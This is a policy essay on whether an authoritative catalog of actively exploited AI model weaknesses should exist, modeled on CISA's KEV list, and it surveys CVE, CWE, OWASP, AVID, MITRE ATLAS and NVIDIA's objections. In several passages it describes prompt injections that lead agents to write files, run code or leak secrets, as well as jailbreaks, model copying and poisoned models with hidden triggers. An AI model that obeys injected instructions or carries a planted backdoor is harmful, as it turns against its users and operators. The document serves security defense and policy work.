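# Should there be an authoritative catalog of actively exploited AI model vulnerabilities?

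## How a list of exploited vulnerabilities works in ordinary software

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is a public list of software flaws that attackers have used against real systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of the US government's civilian networks, started the list in November 2021 and now adds about one flaw a day. Civilian federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a set date. No one else has to, but many companies use the list to decide what to fix first.

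The KEV catalog already includes flaws in software built around AI models. On September 2, 2026, CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to AI models from several developers. The same batch included flaws in Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and Starlette, a framework for web services, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). A month earlier, CISA had listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA added another LiteLLM flaw in November.

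All of these are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a login check that an outsider can get past. But an AI model can also be exploited when the code around it is sound. Someone can word a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse, or put instructions on a web page that the model later reads and follows. The hard part of the question is whether such weaknesses belong in a catalog designed for programming mistakes, which depends on some details of how the catalog works.

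### All known flaws, and the few that attackers use

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can use to read or change data without permission, or to stop the product from working. Researchers and vendors disclose thousands of vulnerabilities a month, so defenders need a common way to refer to each one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which CISA sponsors and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, a CVE ID, made up of a year and a number.

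MITRE assigns some CVE IDs itself, but CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that most of the work falls to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations that may assign IDs within an agreed scope. A CNA can be a software vendor, an open-source project, a coordination center, a research group or a company that runs reward programs for bug reports. Joining is voluntary. The CNA first reserves an ID, then publishes a record with a description of the flaw and at least one public reference. If the record turns out to be a mistake, it stays on the list with the status "rejected", so that people can see what happened to it.

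The ID identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate how urgent it is. Defenders have usually judged urgency by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes these scores in its National Vulnerability Database. The basic score reflects how easy a flaw would be to exploit and how much damage would follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it.

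CISA keeps a separate list because an agency that fixed the highest-scoring flaws first would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was attacking, and might get to the dangerous ones too late. According to the explanations that accompany *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the KEV catalog, NIST's database held more than 160,000 flaws, and attackers had publicly exploited under 4% of them. Many flaws with the top rating, "critical", had been exploited only in a laboratory, while some of the most damaging attacks had combined several lower-rated flaws, using one to get in and others to gain more control. Attackers were using 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

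The 4% covers only exploitation that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share must be somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to undermine the argument.

### The catalog and its entries

BOD 22-01 was a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt. The catalog started with roughly 300 entries, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Clarifies Criteria for Adding Vulnerabilities to ‘Must Patch’ List*. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw with a CVE ID from 2021 or later, and six months to fix one with an earlier ID.

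CISA adds a flaw only if it meets three criteria:

1. It has a CVE ID.
2. There is reliable evidence of active exploitation, which includes failed attempts by real attackers but not scanning or research.
3. There is a clear remediation action, such as an update from the vendor.

The third criterion is easy to overlook but matters a good deal for AI. CISA leaves a flaw off the list if there is no clear action for defenders to take, even if attackers are using it every day. For most entries, the action is to apply the vendor's update. If no update exists because the vendor has abandoned the product, agencies have to take it off their networks or at least isolate it.

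CISA gets much of its evidence from security vendors, researchers and other governments, and its staff meet with whoever reports an attack to go over the details. They also search public sources every day. They trust a vendor's notice about its own product, but they trace a news story or another company's press release back to its source. If they still have doubts, they keep an internal note and wait. CISA does not publish this material. SecurityWeek found listed flaws for which there seemed to be no public report of any attack, and had to rely on CISA's assurance that attackers had used every one. The catalog is therefore authoritative in the sense that readers accept its entries because CISA made them.

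The entries themselves are short. Each one in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* consists of:

- the vendor and product
- the CVE ID, a name for the flaw and a description of a sentence or two
- in most cases, a code for the general type of programming mistake
- whether ransomware gangs are known to use the flaw
- the required action
- the date CISA added it and the date by which agencies must act
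- notes, mostly links to the vendor's notice and NIST's record

The catalog has no field for the attacker, the victims or the method of attack. Two flaws that CISA added on November 3, 2021, illustrate the old deadlines. The fix for a 2021 flaw in the Windows print service was due two weeks later, on November 17, and the fix for a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint was due on May 3, 2022.

The catalog had 1,400 entries by September 2025, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, a tracker that copies CISA's data, counted 1,814 in early December 2026. That is little more than 1% even of the 160,000 flaws known in the early years, but the list is growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January 1 and November 27, 2026, against 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the difference arose after July. About 71% of the new entries carry a CVE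 ID from 2026, so CISA is mainly adding recent flaws rather than working through a backlog. The number of vendors with at least one new entry also rose, from 92 to 123.

### The 2026 directive

With one deadline for nearly every new entry, agencies had to treat a flaw on an isolated office computer like the same flaw on a public web server. On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 order, along with an older one from 2019 on systems that face the internet, with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. In announcing it, CISA (2026) argued that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attacks. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by severity score, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* points out. They ask four yes-or-no questions instead:

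- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploitation give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its own answers to the last three for each CVE ID, so agencies only have to work out for themselves which of their systems are exposed. Four questions with two answers each make sixteen combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every one of them (CERT/CC is a center that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, and SSVC is the method of sorting them on which the directive draws). Arranged so that the effect of a KEV entry is visible, they look like this:

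| Exposed system | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | partial | next major upgrade | 14 days |
| no | no | total | next major upgrade | 14 days |
| no | yes | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| no | yes | total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| yes | no | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| yes | no | total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
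| yes | yes | partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| yes | yes | total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in, since an update fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an attacker who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance would have agencies decide within two hours of a new entry whether it needs triage, save the evidence before installing the update, and finish a report within 72 hours.

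A KEV entry therefore still shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows, and in the eighth it adds the triage. The biggest change is in the first two rows, where a flaw that could have waited for the next upgrade, perhaps for years, must be fixed within two weeks. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency, only about 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an explainer by Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners.

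Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines in full. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. This matters for AI because many models are offered as cloud services.

In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein considers the three-day deadline close to unrealistic. It also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws for which no update exists. The second omission is unsurprising given the third criterion for an entry, but it means the whole system depends on an update being available.

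### One entry from disclosure to deadline

The LiteLLM flaw from September shows the steps in order. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, is a CNA. It reserved the identifier CVE-2026-59822 on July 7, 2026, and published the record a day later, according to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026). According to NIST's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), an outsider without a valid key could get past LiteLLM's login check and reach the tools connected to it. Version 1.84.0 fixed this. GitHub rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or "high", and NIST had not added its own score.

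For the next seven weeks it was one of many high-rated flaws. Under the table above, an agency whose copy of LiteLLM could not be reached from the internet could have waited 60 days or longer to fix it. On August 26, Microsoft described break-ins involving LiteLLM and other AI software, in which attackers stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A day later the security company Wiz reported sustained attacks on its honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders, including activity against LiteLLM. CISA listed the flaw on September 2 with a due date of September 16. Five of the other six flaws it added that day were due on September 5. It is not public whether the attacks that Microsoft and Wiz saw used this particular flaw, or whether those attacks led CISA to list it.

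The process went smoothly because everyone involved could refer to the same product, known range of affected versions, and version that fixed the problem.

### From software to models

LiteLLM belongs to one layer of an AI system, the serving software, which loads a model or passes requests to it and returns the answers. Attackers can target the other layers too. The application is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and it often connects the model to files, email and other programs. Model behavior is how the trained model responds to text. Attackers exploit it with jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injection, which gets it to follow instructions that an attacker has placed in something it reads. Attackers can also steal or alter the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, or tamper with the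 training data to plant a hidden behavior, which produces a poisoned model.

Ordinary bugs in the first two layers fit the KEV catalog as it is, and CISA already lists them. For weaknesses in a model itself, the case for a catalog rests on five premises:

1. Existing records of AI weaknesses leave a gap that a new list would fill.
2. Weaknesses of models can be named one by one.
3. Someone can confirm that attackers are exploiting a particular weakness.
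4. Defenders can do something about an entry once they have read it.
5. What defenders gain from the list outweighs what attackers learn from it.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 apply the three KEV criteria to AI models. The argument needs all five premises, but some may well hold for poisoned models and fail for jailbreaks, for example, so a narrower catalog could still make sense. The following sections test the premises in order.

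## Existing public records of AI weaknesses and what each leaves out

The first premise of the case for a catalog is that existing records of AI weaknesses leave a gap. Many such records already exist. MITRE keeps several that cover AI, and a few nonprofits, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a growing number of security companies keep others. Several of these records contain no vulnerabilities, and hardly any show whether attackers are using one.

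### Five kinds of record

The LiteLLM flaw that CISA listed in September 2026 helps to tell the kinds apart:

- An identifier names one flaw in one product. CVE-2026-59822 stands for the faulty login check in LiteLLM and nothing else.
- A class of weakness covers every flaw that comes from the same sort of mistake. Faulty login checks are a class, and a great many products have had one.
- An attack technique is something an attacker does, such as breaking in through a server that faces the internet. It may rely on a flaw, but sometimes a stolen password is enough.
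- An incident is an event with a date and usually a victim, such as a company losing its credentials to intruders.
- An exploited-flaw list, such as the KEV catalog, picks out the identified flaws that attackers have used.

CISA builds its list from two of the other kinds of record, identifiers and incidents, so it excludes any weakness without an identifier, no matter how many incidents that weakness has caused.

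Suppose attackers mislead an AI assistant by hiding instructions in the emails it reads. Public records already list this type of weakness and the attack technique, and someone may record the incident if a victim comes forward. But a company can't easily look up whether attackers are currently doing this to the particular assistant it uses, which is where any gap in the records lies.

### Identifiers and classes of weakness

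The CVE list gained 2,130 AI-related flaws in 2025, according to *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by the security company Trend Micro. That was 34.6% more than the year before and 4.42% of all new entries, both records. But the growing categories that Trend Micro singles out are programs around the models: tools for language models, servers that connect models to other programs, and older machine-learning and graphics-chip software.

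Some CVE records involve a model's behavior. AVID's *Database*, a nonprofit's collection of AI failures, includes two examples. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, a prompt injection could make the agent write files where it shouldn't (CVE-2025-32018). In GPT Academic, a tool for working with research papers, a prompt injection could let an attacker run code on the machine (CVE-2024-10954). In both cases the vendor could change the product to limit the damage a misled model could do, even if the model remained just as easy to mislead.

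An identifier can also be disputed when people disagree about whether something is a flaw. Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads across many computers, had a feature that accepted jobs without checking who sent them. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that security scans ignored the feature because people could not agree whether it was a vulnerability, and attackers exploited it for seven months. So even for ordinary software, a list that starts from identifiers can miss an attack that is well under way.

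The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains with funding from CISA, defines types of mistakes and gives examples and advice on avoiding each one. KEV entries use CWE numbers to identify the type of mistake involved. MITRE issues a new version a few times a year. Only a handful of the more than 900 classes are specific to AI. One from 2018 covers recognition systems that mishandle inputs altered to fool them. Two from 2024 concern generative AI. One covers products that use a model's output without checking it, and the other covers products that build prompts in which the model can't tell the developer's instructions from text supplied by outsiders.

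That last class is prompt injection, but the definition puts the fault in the product that assembles the prompt, so the class is easy to attach to a CVE ID for an application like Cursor. How to handle a weakness in the model itself is less clear. MITRE has been working on this. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) announced a plan to work with the AI working groups that advise the CWE and CVE programs to produce vulnerability reports that others can verify and reproduce.

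A weakness class can't really show what attackers are exploiting now, because someone is always exploiting a flaw in a class as broad as faulty login checks. In 2023 MITRE ranked the classes by how often they appeared in the KEV catalog, but it could do so only because CISA had already listed the individual flaws. Nobody could identify those flaws from the classes alone.

The best-known list of AI weaknesses is broader still. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, published its Top 10 for language model applications in 2023 and revised it for 2025. Prompt injection ranked first both times. The 2025 edition also includes poisoned data and models, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Volunteers with experience in the field choose the ten risks, mostly by judgment, and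 illustrate them with scenarios. Developers can use the list to check a design, but it doesn't cover particular product versions, and a revision every year or two would be far too slow for reporting attacks.

### Incidents

Since 2020, the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, has collected events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. People submit public reports, mostly news stories, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. It now has well over a thousand incidents.

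Many of the entries involve no attack on an AI system. One early entry is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In others, criminals cloned a voice to defraud a family or a company, and the AI worked as its makers intended. Only a minority involve someone turning an AI system against its owner or its safeguards, and only those would matter for a catalog of exploited weaknesses. Even in those cases, news stories seldom give the model's version or explain the technical failure. AVID draws the same contrast with its own collection, which includes reproducible details down to specific models and datasets.

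The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, launched in 2023, works on a larger scale with less human judgment. Software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those about harm from AI and groups the ones that describe the same event. The OECD separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have occurred. The monitor is useful to governments that want to know which kinds of harm are growing. For security teams, it has the same drawbacks as the AI Incident Database, and because it relies on press coverage, it misses attacks that journalists don't hear about.

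Security companies run trackers that are closer to what a defender needs. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* gives each event a date and a severity score out of 10, and its entries ran well into October 2026. But the score does not separate real attacks from demonstrations. The tracker gave 7.1 to a theft in which attackers stole the keys that customers of OpenCode, a coding tool, used to pay for AI models, leaving some victims with charges of more than $1,000 overnight. It gave 5.6 to a researcher's demonstration that hidden instructions could lead ChatGPT to leak a test secret from a private code repository. CISA would count only the theft as exploitation. Readers can work this out from the descriptions, but most people will sort by the score.

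#### AI Incident Sharing

MITRE tried to avoid relying on public reports. In the fall of 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group funded by companies, opened a website called AI Incident Sharing. More than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, worked on the project. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system. According to MITRE (2024), it removes identifying details and passes the report on to a group of trusted members. An organization that submits an incident is considered for membership, which gives it some reason to report.

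The form covers much of what a catalog would need. Colter and colleagues list the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The data follow STIX 2.1, a standard format that security teams already use to share threat information, so a member's existing tools should be able to read them.

MITRE compared AI Incident Sharing with two others it operates, the CVE list and a program in which the aviation industry shares safety data. The aviation program is the closer match, because the CVE list is public and AI Incident Sharing depends on confidentiality. A company that has just had an AI system compromised has little reason to announce it. CISA also keeps its evidence private, but it publishes its conclusion that a vulnerability is being exploited. The launch announcement for AI Incident Sharing describes no such publication, so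 a company outside the trusted group learns nothing directly from the scheme.

It is also hard to tell how much the scheme is used. Sundar promised faster sharing in the plan for 2025. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, summed up what the same project had achieved and did not mention the scheme. None of these announcements gives the number of incidents received. The omission doesn't prove that the scheme has failed, but success would have been an obvious thing to report.

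### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, covers accidental model failures as well as attacks. Its reports each describe one occurrence of a failure, with evidence, while its vulnerability entries describe failures that recur.

AVID, a database set up to record AI vulnerabilities, started with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In early 2026, Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced a rebuilt database with 277 new reports and no new vulnerabilities. The field had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so AVID stopped adding them to wait for a definition that other organizations would accept.

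The reports come from quite different places. Of the first 175 numbered in 2026:

- 58 are software flaws that already had a CVE ID
- 66 are jailbreaks or prompt injections, of which 52 worked on more than one model
- 51 are results from garak, an open-source scanner that runs a battery of tests on a model, all of them on one version of Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI

AVID grades reports by the strength of the evidence that a failure exists, regardless of whether an attacker has ever used it. An "issue" rests on one example or a handful, and an "advisory" on several incidents. A "measurement" includes data and a number, and a "detection" is a measurement that passes some threshold or statistical test. A jailbreak that a researcher tested a thousand times therefore gets a higher grade than one that a criminal used and a victim reported.

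AVID's public list also has no column for exploitation, only for each report's number, description, type and date. CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, to its KEV catalog in May 2025, but AVID lists it as an advisory, like the other 57 software flaws.

AVID could easily add exploitation status for software flaws, because its tools can already import NIST's records by CVE ID and CISA publishes its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in machine-readable form. No such list exists for jailbreaks, which is the clearest gap in any of these records.

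AVID is trying to keep up by automating its work. It planned a release every one to two weeks, and one of its tools uses an AI agent to turn a web page into a draft report. Its records can carry labels from several classification schemes, including ATLAS techniques. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* presents a smaller project that collects reports on weaknesses of openly available models, mainly so developers and users know which problems to expect. Like AVID, it starts from analysis of the models rather than from attacks.

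### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is organized around what attackers do. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, an introduction by the security training company CyberDefenders, MITRE developed ATLAS with Microsoft and others, first in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and from 2021 under its current name.

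#### How ATLAS is organized

The main part of ATLAS is a table in which each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some with sub-techniques. ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a company's network toward an AI system behaves like any other intruder.

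The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access the attacker has to the model, from sending it questions over the internet to having a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practice on or poisoning the real one. MITRE ATLAS (2026) notes that attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders have little chance of interfering.

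ATLAS also has mitigations and case studies. Mitigations are general measures, such as logging how people use a model or keeping an inventory of its components and training data. Each case study describes one attack and matches each step to a technique. In one, Microsoft's own testers queried an internal model until they could build a copy, looked for inputs the copy got wrong, and then used those inputs against the original.

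Sixteen companies took part in the project's latest phase, which ended in April 2026. The September 2025 version of ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). By May 2026, CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Much of the growth relates to AI agents, which give attackers more to exploit because they can act on their own. MITRE has also switched to monthly releases.

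MITRE now writes rapid response reports for urgent cases. In February 2026 it also published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks without constant supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and looked for the ones attackers depended on most. Blocking one such technique can stop several different attacks.

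#### The maturity scale

MITRE says ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by testers, so its 57 case studies are not all cases of exploitation. CyberDefenders mistakenly describes them as real attacks on real systems, though its first example is the Microsoft exercise.

Since September 2025 MITRE has helped readers with this by giving techniques one of three labels for the evidence behind them:

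- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a malicious attacker has used it in a real incident against such a system.

The labels are in a data file that anyone can download, so a security team can extract the realized techniques automatically. The ATLAS website also has a filter for the labels.

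The labels reflect what somebody has documented, so "feasible" does not mean that attackers aren't using a technique. In the July 2026 release, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which means collecting openly available models, data and code for use in an attack, is labeled realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only demonstrated. Reading journal articles and conference proceedings to learn about a target's AI is labeled feasible, although attackers have almost certainly done it.

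The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind but says its coverage lags behind new threats, with gaps in harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems of several agents. The report also criticizes ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than covering possible future ones, and for not prescribing safeguards. MITRE has since added a good deal on agents, so that part of the criticism is dated. Relying on documented attacks may be a fault in a planning tool, but it is an advantage for anyone who wants to know what attackers are already doing.

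### The records compared

The table sets these records beside the CVE list and the KEV catalog.

| Record | What one entry describes | Evidence required | Keeper | How current | Shows what attackers exploit now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | a flaw in a product | description and a public reference | MITRE and the CNAs, sponsored by CISA | new entries daily | no |
| KEV catalog | an exploited flaw in a product | CVE ID, reliable evidence of attacks, clear action | CISA | about one new entry a day | yes, if the flaw has a CVE ID |
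| CWE | a class of mistake | agreed definition with examples | MITRE | a few versions a year | no |
| OWASP Top 10 | a broad risk | expert judgment | OWASP volunteers | editions for 2023 and 2025 | no |
| AI Incident Database | a harmful event or near miss | public reports, mostly news | Responsible AI Collaborative | continuous | no, though some events are attacks |
| OECD monitor | an event in the news | press coverage | OECD | continuous | no |
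| AI Incident Sharing | an attack or accident | the submitter's account | MITRE | open since 2024, volume unknown | perhaps, but only to members |
| AVID | one occurrence of a failure | from a single example to a statistical test | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | rebuilt in early 2026 | no |
| ATLAS | an attack technique | research, a realistic test or a real attack | MITRE | monthly | in part, through the "realized" label |

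CISA already lists ordinary bugs in AI software, so there is almost no gap there. It may miss a disputed flaw like Ray's, but the remedy is to settle such disputes sooner. The case for a new catalog therefore depends on weaknesses in the models themselves.

Opponents of a new list have a good argument that ATLAS may already provide most of what is needed. Its "realized" label separates what attackers have done from what researchers have shown to be possible, as the KEV catalog does, and its case studies name the products and describe what happened. A technique may also be the right unit for this kind of weakness. If a jailbreak works on several models, as most of those in AVID do, a separate entry for each model would make the list longer without adding much information. Defenders mainly need to know that attackers use the technique, and ATLAS already provides that information every month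 for free.

I would not dismiss this, but the label falls short in two ways.

 

One omission is when a technique was last used. A single incident of any age is enough to make a technique realized, and the technique's entry has no field for the date of the latest attack. A technique that criminals used once, years ago, looks the same as one they are using this week. CISA's deadlines of three or fourteen days would make little sense if they were based on such a label.

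An ATLAS technique also doesn't identify a specific thing for a defender to fix. Each KEV entry is tied to a product, while ATLAS has about 101 techniques for the whole of AI. Its "realized" label on prompt injection would help a defender set priorities about as much as a notice that criminals are sending phishing emails. Defenders can't prevent some realized techniques, such as collecting public models.

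MITRE could partly solve the first problem without a new catalog by adding the month of the latest confirmed attack to each realized technique. The reports that reach AI Incident Sharing might supply the dates, if members agreed to publish them. The second problem is harder, because an entry that points to something fixable has to name a weakness in a particular model or product. AVID stopped adding vulnerabilities because nobody could agree on how to define one, and the keeper of a new list would need a definition before writing its first entry.

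## What counts as a vulnerability of an AI model

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define vulnerabilities to include weaknesses that expose or alter data or stop a product from working, as well as conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. CNAs must apply this definition to AI as they would to any other product, and they may not reject a report solely because the product is AI.

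Telling one weakness from another is harder. A CVE record must name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability. It should also list the affected versions and give enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. To decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) consider whether a vendor could fix one without fixing the other. If so, each flaw should get its own ID. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign one ID to both.

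Whole categories of weakness normally don't get a CVE ID. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) classifies nine of the ten entries in an OWASP Top 10 list as such categories. Much of the dispute about AI models is over whether a jailbreak is a weakness in a particular product or a category of weakness that nearly all AI models share.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

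The most detailed argument that models should not get CVE IDs comes from the chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes software for running models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the fact that a model is a file of numbers. It does nothing until a framework loads it and an application gives it something to work on. According to NVIDIA, most proposals for a model CVE turn out to describe one of three things:

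- a bug in the software around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions
- a supply chain problem, such as weights that someone altered before the user downloaded them
- statistical behavior that comes with machine learning, such as memorizing some of the training data

Software bugs can already get CVE IDs. NVIDIA would leave supply chain problems to checks on where a model came from, and have application developers deal with its statistical behavior.

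NVIDIA compares the model to a database to explain why the application is at fault. In a blind SQL injection, an attacker sends a database a long series of queries through a badly written website and works out the database's contents bit by bit. The database processes each query correctly, but the website should not have passed the queries on, so the website gets the CVE ID. In NVIDIA's view, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the application should have limited who could query the model or checked its output.

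NVIDIA then proposes two questions for any suggested model CVE. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case, and goes through the main types of attack to show why:

| Attack | Where the fault lies, in NVIDIA's view | What could get a CVE ID |
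|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it many times | the service allows too many queries or returns too much detail | the application or service |
| Recovering training data from a model's answers | the system around the model does not limit or monitor queries | the application or service |
| Misleading inputs, including jailbreaks | the application does not detect or contain them | the application |
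| Malicious code that runs when a model file loads | the file format or the framework allows it | the framework |
| Deliberately poisoned training data | the planted behavior is in the weights | possibly the model |

The last row is NVIDIA's one exception. Poisoning leaves a defect in a particular set of weights, and a hidden trigger often sets it off. Testers can reproduce the defect, and other models don't have it. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve something like a CVE ID, but thinks that checking the origin of data and models would often work better.

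The first question is weaker than the second because its answer depends on what counts as a model's intended job. If the job is only to turn inputs into outputs, no model can fail at it, and the answer will always be no. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak defeats that training. The comparison with databases is also weak. A website can pass a visitor's text to a database in a form that the database will never treat as a command. Application developers have no comparable way to separate instructions from data in a language model, so it is less clear that the application is to blame.

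When applications are vulnerable because they rely on another product, the CVE Program's rules give each application its own ID if there is a secure way to use that product, and one ID to all of them if there isn't. Whether a thousand prompt injections count as a thousand vulnerabilities or one would then depend on whether anyone can build a secure application on a language model. Under the rules, CNAs that are unsure should give each application its own ID, so in practice they would reach NVIDIA's answer for prompt injection even if NVIDIA is wrong about whose fault it is.

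The second question is much harder to get around, as a proposal from the other side of the debate illustrates. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) calls for a separate database of AI vulnerabilities and lists 15 fields that each entry should have, including an ID, the affected model and version, the root cause, a severity score and the mitigation. Its worked example is an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data.

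The sample entry covers machine-learning services from Google and Amazon and gives the version as "2017". The root cause is that the services returned a full list of probabilities with each answer, and the suggested remedies include returning fewer probabilities or rounding them. The same cause and remedies would apply to any other service that returned such a list. An engineer could learn from the entry how to protect a service, but the names and version number add almost nothing.

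### Proposals for a wider definition

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, draws a different conclusion from the same exception. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE Program was designed to record mistakes in products and leaves out harmful objects, such as poisoned datasets or models with a planted backdoor. The company wants a catalog and a system of identifiers for these, preferably built into existing programs like CVE, because security teams already use those and would adopt the additions faster.

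Palo Alto Networks somewhat overstates the gap for poisoned models. The rules bar CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so ordinary malware never gets a CVE ID. But CNAs may assign one to a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, and the examples in the rules include backdoors and trojan horses. A tampered copy of a well-known model seems to fit. Palo Alto Networks has a better case for models built as traps, which are closer to malware, and for datasets, which aren't obviously products.

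In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose replacing "vulnerability" with the broader term "flaw", which they define as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. A flaw could be a security problem or a bias against some group of users. They suggest a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on CVE, and a process for judging whether a reported flaw is valid.

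Cattell and colleagues think the CVE approach doesn't carry over directly to AI models because many important problems with models have nothing to do with security and because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report that describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter is useful. Cases between these two need statistical evidence, and Cattell and colleagues expect someone to judge each on its merits.

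How well "flaw" works depends on what the developer has said the model is for. Cattell and colleagues would check the model card, where developers describe a model's intended uses. This gives the judges something to compare a report against, but it also rewards developers for being vague, since a model can hardly depart from a purpose that was never clearly stated. The breadth of the definition matters less for a list of exploited weaknesses, because requiring evidence of an attacker would exclude most biases and ordinary mistakes anyway.

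The existing system treated models unevenly in early cases. Cattell and colleagues found two machine-learning CVEs that MITRE had recognized. One let an attacker run code on a computer by way of a language model (CVE-2023-29374). The other let attackers study Proofpoint's email security product closely enough to build a copy of its model (CVE-2019-20634). Around the same time, the company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about it, but it never got a CVE ID. The Proofpoint and Cylance products both used a model to recognize malicious material, and researchers had found a way to defeat each.

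In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues doubt that anyone should collect model weaknesses at all. Their group includes researchers from IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Germany's federal office for information security and the nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database. Like NVIDIA, they point out that the known attacks work on almost any model and that ATLAS already describes them. They conclude that reporting should record which weaknesses attackers exploit, since the weaknesses themselves are already known.

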